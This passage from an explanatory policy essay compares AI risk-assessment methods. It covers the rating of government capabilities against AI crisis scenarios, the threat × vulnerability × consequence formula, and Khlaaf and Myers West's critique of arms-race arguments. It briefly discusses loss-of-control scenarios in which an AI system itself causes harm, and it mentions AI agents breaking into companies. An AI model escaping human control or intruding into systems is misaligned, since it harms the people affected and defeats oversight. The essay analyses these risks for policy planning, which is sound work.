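Finally, they applied different decision rules to the ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, and a stricter rule counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models in use. Coordination seems useful in many crises but rarely enough to end one.

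In at least one loss-of-control scenario, the team rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all of them only 28% of the time. Across loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the pairings of a capability with a scenario involved a capability the government would need but couldn't produce in time, compared with 36% for cyber threats.

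These results are too weak to support a spending decision. The team identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The figure of 12 is also the highest for any loss-of-control scenario, and scenarios within a class differed as much as the classes did. A response with one capability missing might still save many lives. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific rankings as tentative. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take up to five ratings for each of 1,820 pairings, so they suggest dividing the work among many experts.

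The method also keeps some of the weaknesses of military planning. The researchers decline to estimate how likely each scenario is, so they count all scenarios equally. Anyone who adds a second, similar cyberattack to the library gives cyberattacks more weight, much as the American planners did with terrorism. The team also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or visible harm, which leaves out much of the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. None of the rated capabilities was indispensable in the scenario "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list of capabilities may have a gap, or that emergency response may be the wrong tool for it.

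Some of their advice would be sensible even if the ratings were wrong. They recommend that governments name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis and check beforehand whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. They cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that people built such contacts only after each crisis had started. Naming an agency takes few resources, so a government doesn't need precise estimates to justify it.

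### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

AI policy has also borrowed a formula from national security. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who might act, why, and with what abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in technology, institutions and society that could let them succeed. Consequence covers the size, duration and wider effects of the harm. Analysts often multiply the three:

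Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that criminals attack a hospital, a 10% chance that an attack succeeds, and a loss of $50 million if it does. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 40% and the chance of success to 15%, the expected loss triples to $3 million. Good backups that cut the damage to $20 million would reduce the expected loss to $1.2 million, even if the AI model remained just as capable.

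Dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence is close to the formula of frequency, probability and loss that AI researchers use. Both have an advantage over a capability score because each part suggests a different remedy. A developer can restrict access to reduce the threat, a hospital can fix its software to reduce its vulnerability, and backups can reduce the consequence. The Federation of American Scientists recommends work on all three because no single measure will be enough.

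The formula fits less well when nobody is attacking. A chatbot can make a user more isolated without anyone wanting to harm her. If an analyst enters zero for the threat, the product is zero however badly she suffers. Analysts could fix this by counting accidents and ordinary use as threats, but "threat" would then lose much of its meaning. Loss of control is similarly difficult to fit, because the AI system might be both the actor that causes harm and the weakness that lets it happen. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy whether the actor they have in mind is a human, a human working with AI, or the AI system itself.

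Multiplication can also mislead when the factors depend on each other. Attackers tend to choose weakly defended targets, so a hospital that fixes its software may reduce the threat it faces as well as its vulnerability. If the attackers then choose a nearby hospital instead, the risk has only moved, and an analyst would have to examine both hospitals together to notice.

### The criticism of arms-race reasoning

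Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think military comparisons have already done damage. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed race with China, along with speculation about human extinction, to justify weaker standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. In their view, this lets technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable, whereas Starr thought technologists should only measure the risk. They also think lower standards could weaken the United States, because unreliable military systems help its enemies.

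Khlaaf and Myers West propose using more military practice, specifically established safety engineering. Engineers would start with a particular use and a risk limit agreed by public bodies. They would then look for ways the system could fail, check that it meets its specification, and check separately that it does its job in realistic conditions. A safety case would bring this evidence together. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use that term without a clear limit on risk, and that general tests of ability can't replace tests for a specific job. They cite reports that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

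Khlaaf and Myers West want the kind of precision found in safety integrity levels, which specify how reliably a protective function must work. The strictest of the four levels allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the function is needed, and the weakest allows up to one in ten. To support the strictest claim by testing alone, a developer would need about 37,000 consecutive trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Engineers can often infer a valve's reliability from its parts, but this is much harder with a neural network. Many uses of frontier models would probably fail such a standard. Khlaaf and Myers West would accept that, because they think many AI systems would prove unfit for military use if judged by standard safety engineering.

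The Pentagon's January memo, written nine months after their paper, supports the claim that talk of a race lowers standards. It lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove when they hold back experiments and deployment, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Officials who must report on speed every month have an obvious reason to waive too many of these rules, though some may cause delay without making anyone safer. The memo doesn't specify which ones the board would waive.

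Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame technologists for weakening safety standards, but a government department wrote the memo, and in the dispute with Anthropic the company wanted more restrictions while the Pentagon wanted fewer. Their dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative is also harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into real companies. They are right that tests of a model's general capabilities are a poor way to approve it for a particular military job, but such tests can reveal a hazard that nobody would have included in the specification.

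Speed and careful engineering don't always conflict. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which is about American defence, accepts that the military has to adopt AI faster than it adopted earlier technologies. It suggests that a shared database of common hazards would let each team assess risks more quickly and consistently. However, a list of known hazards won't help with an AI ability that nobody expected.
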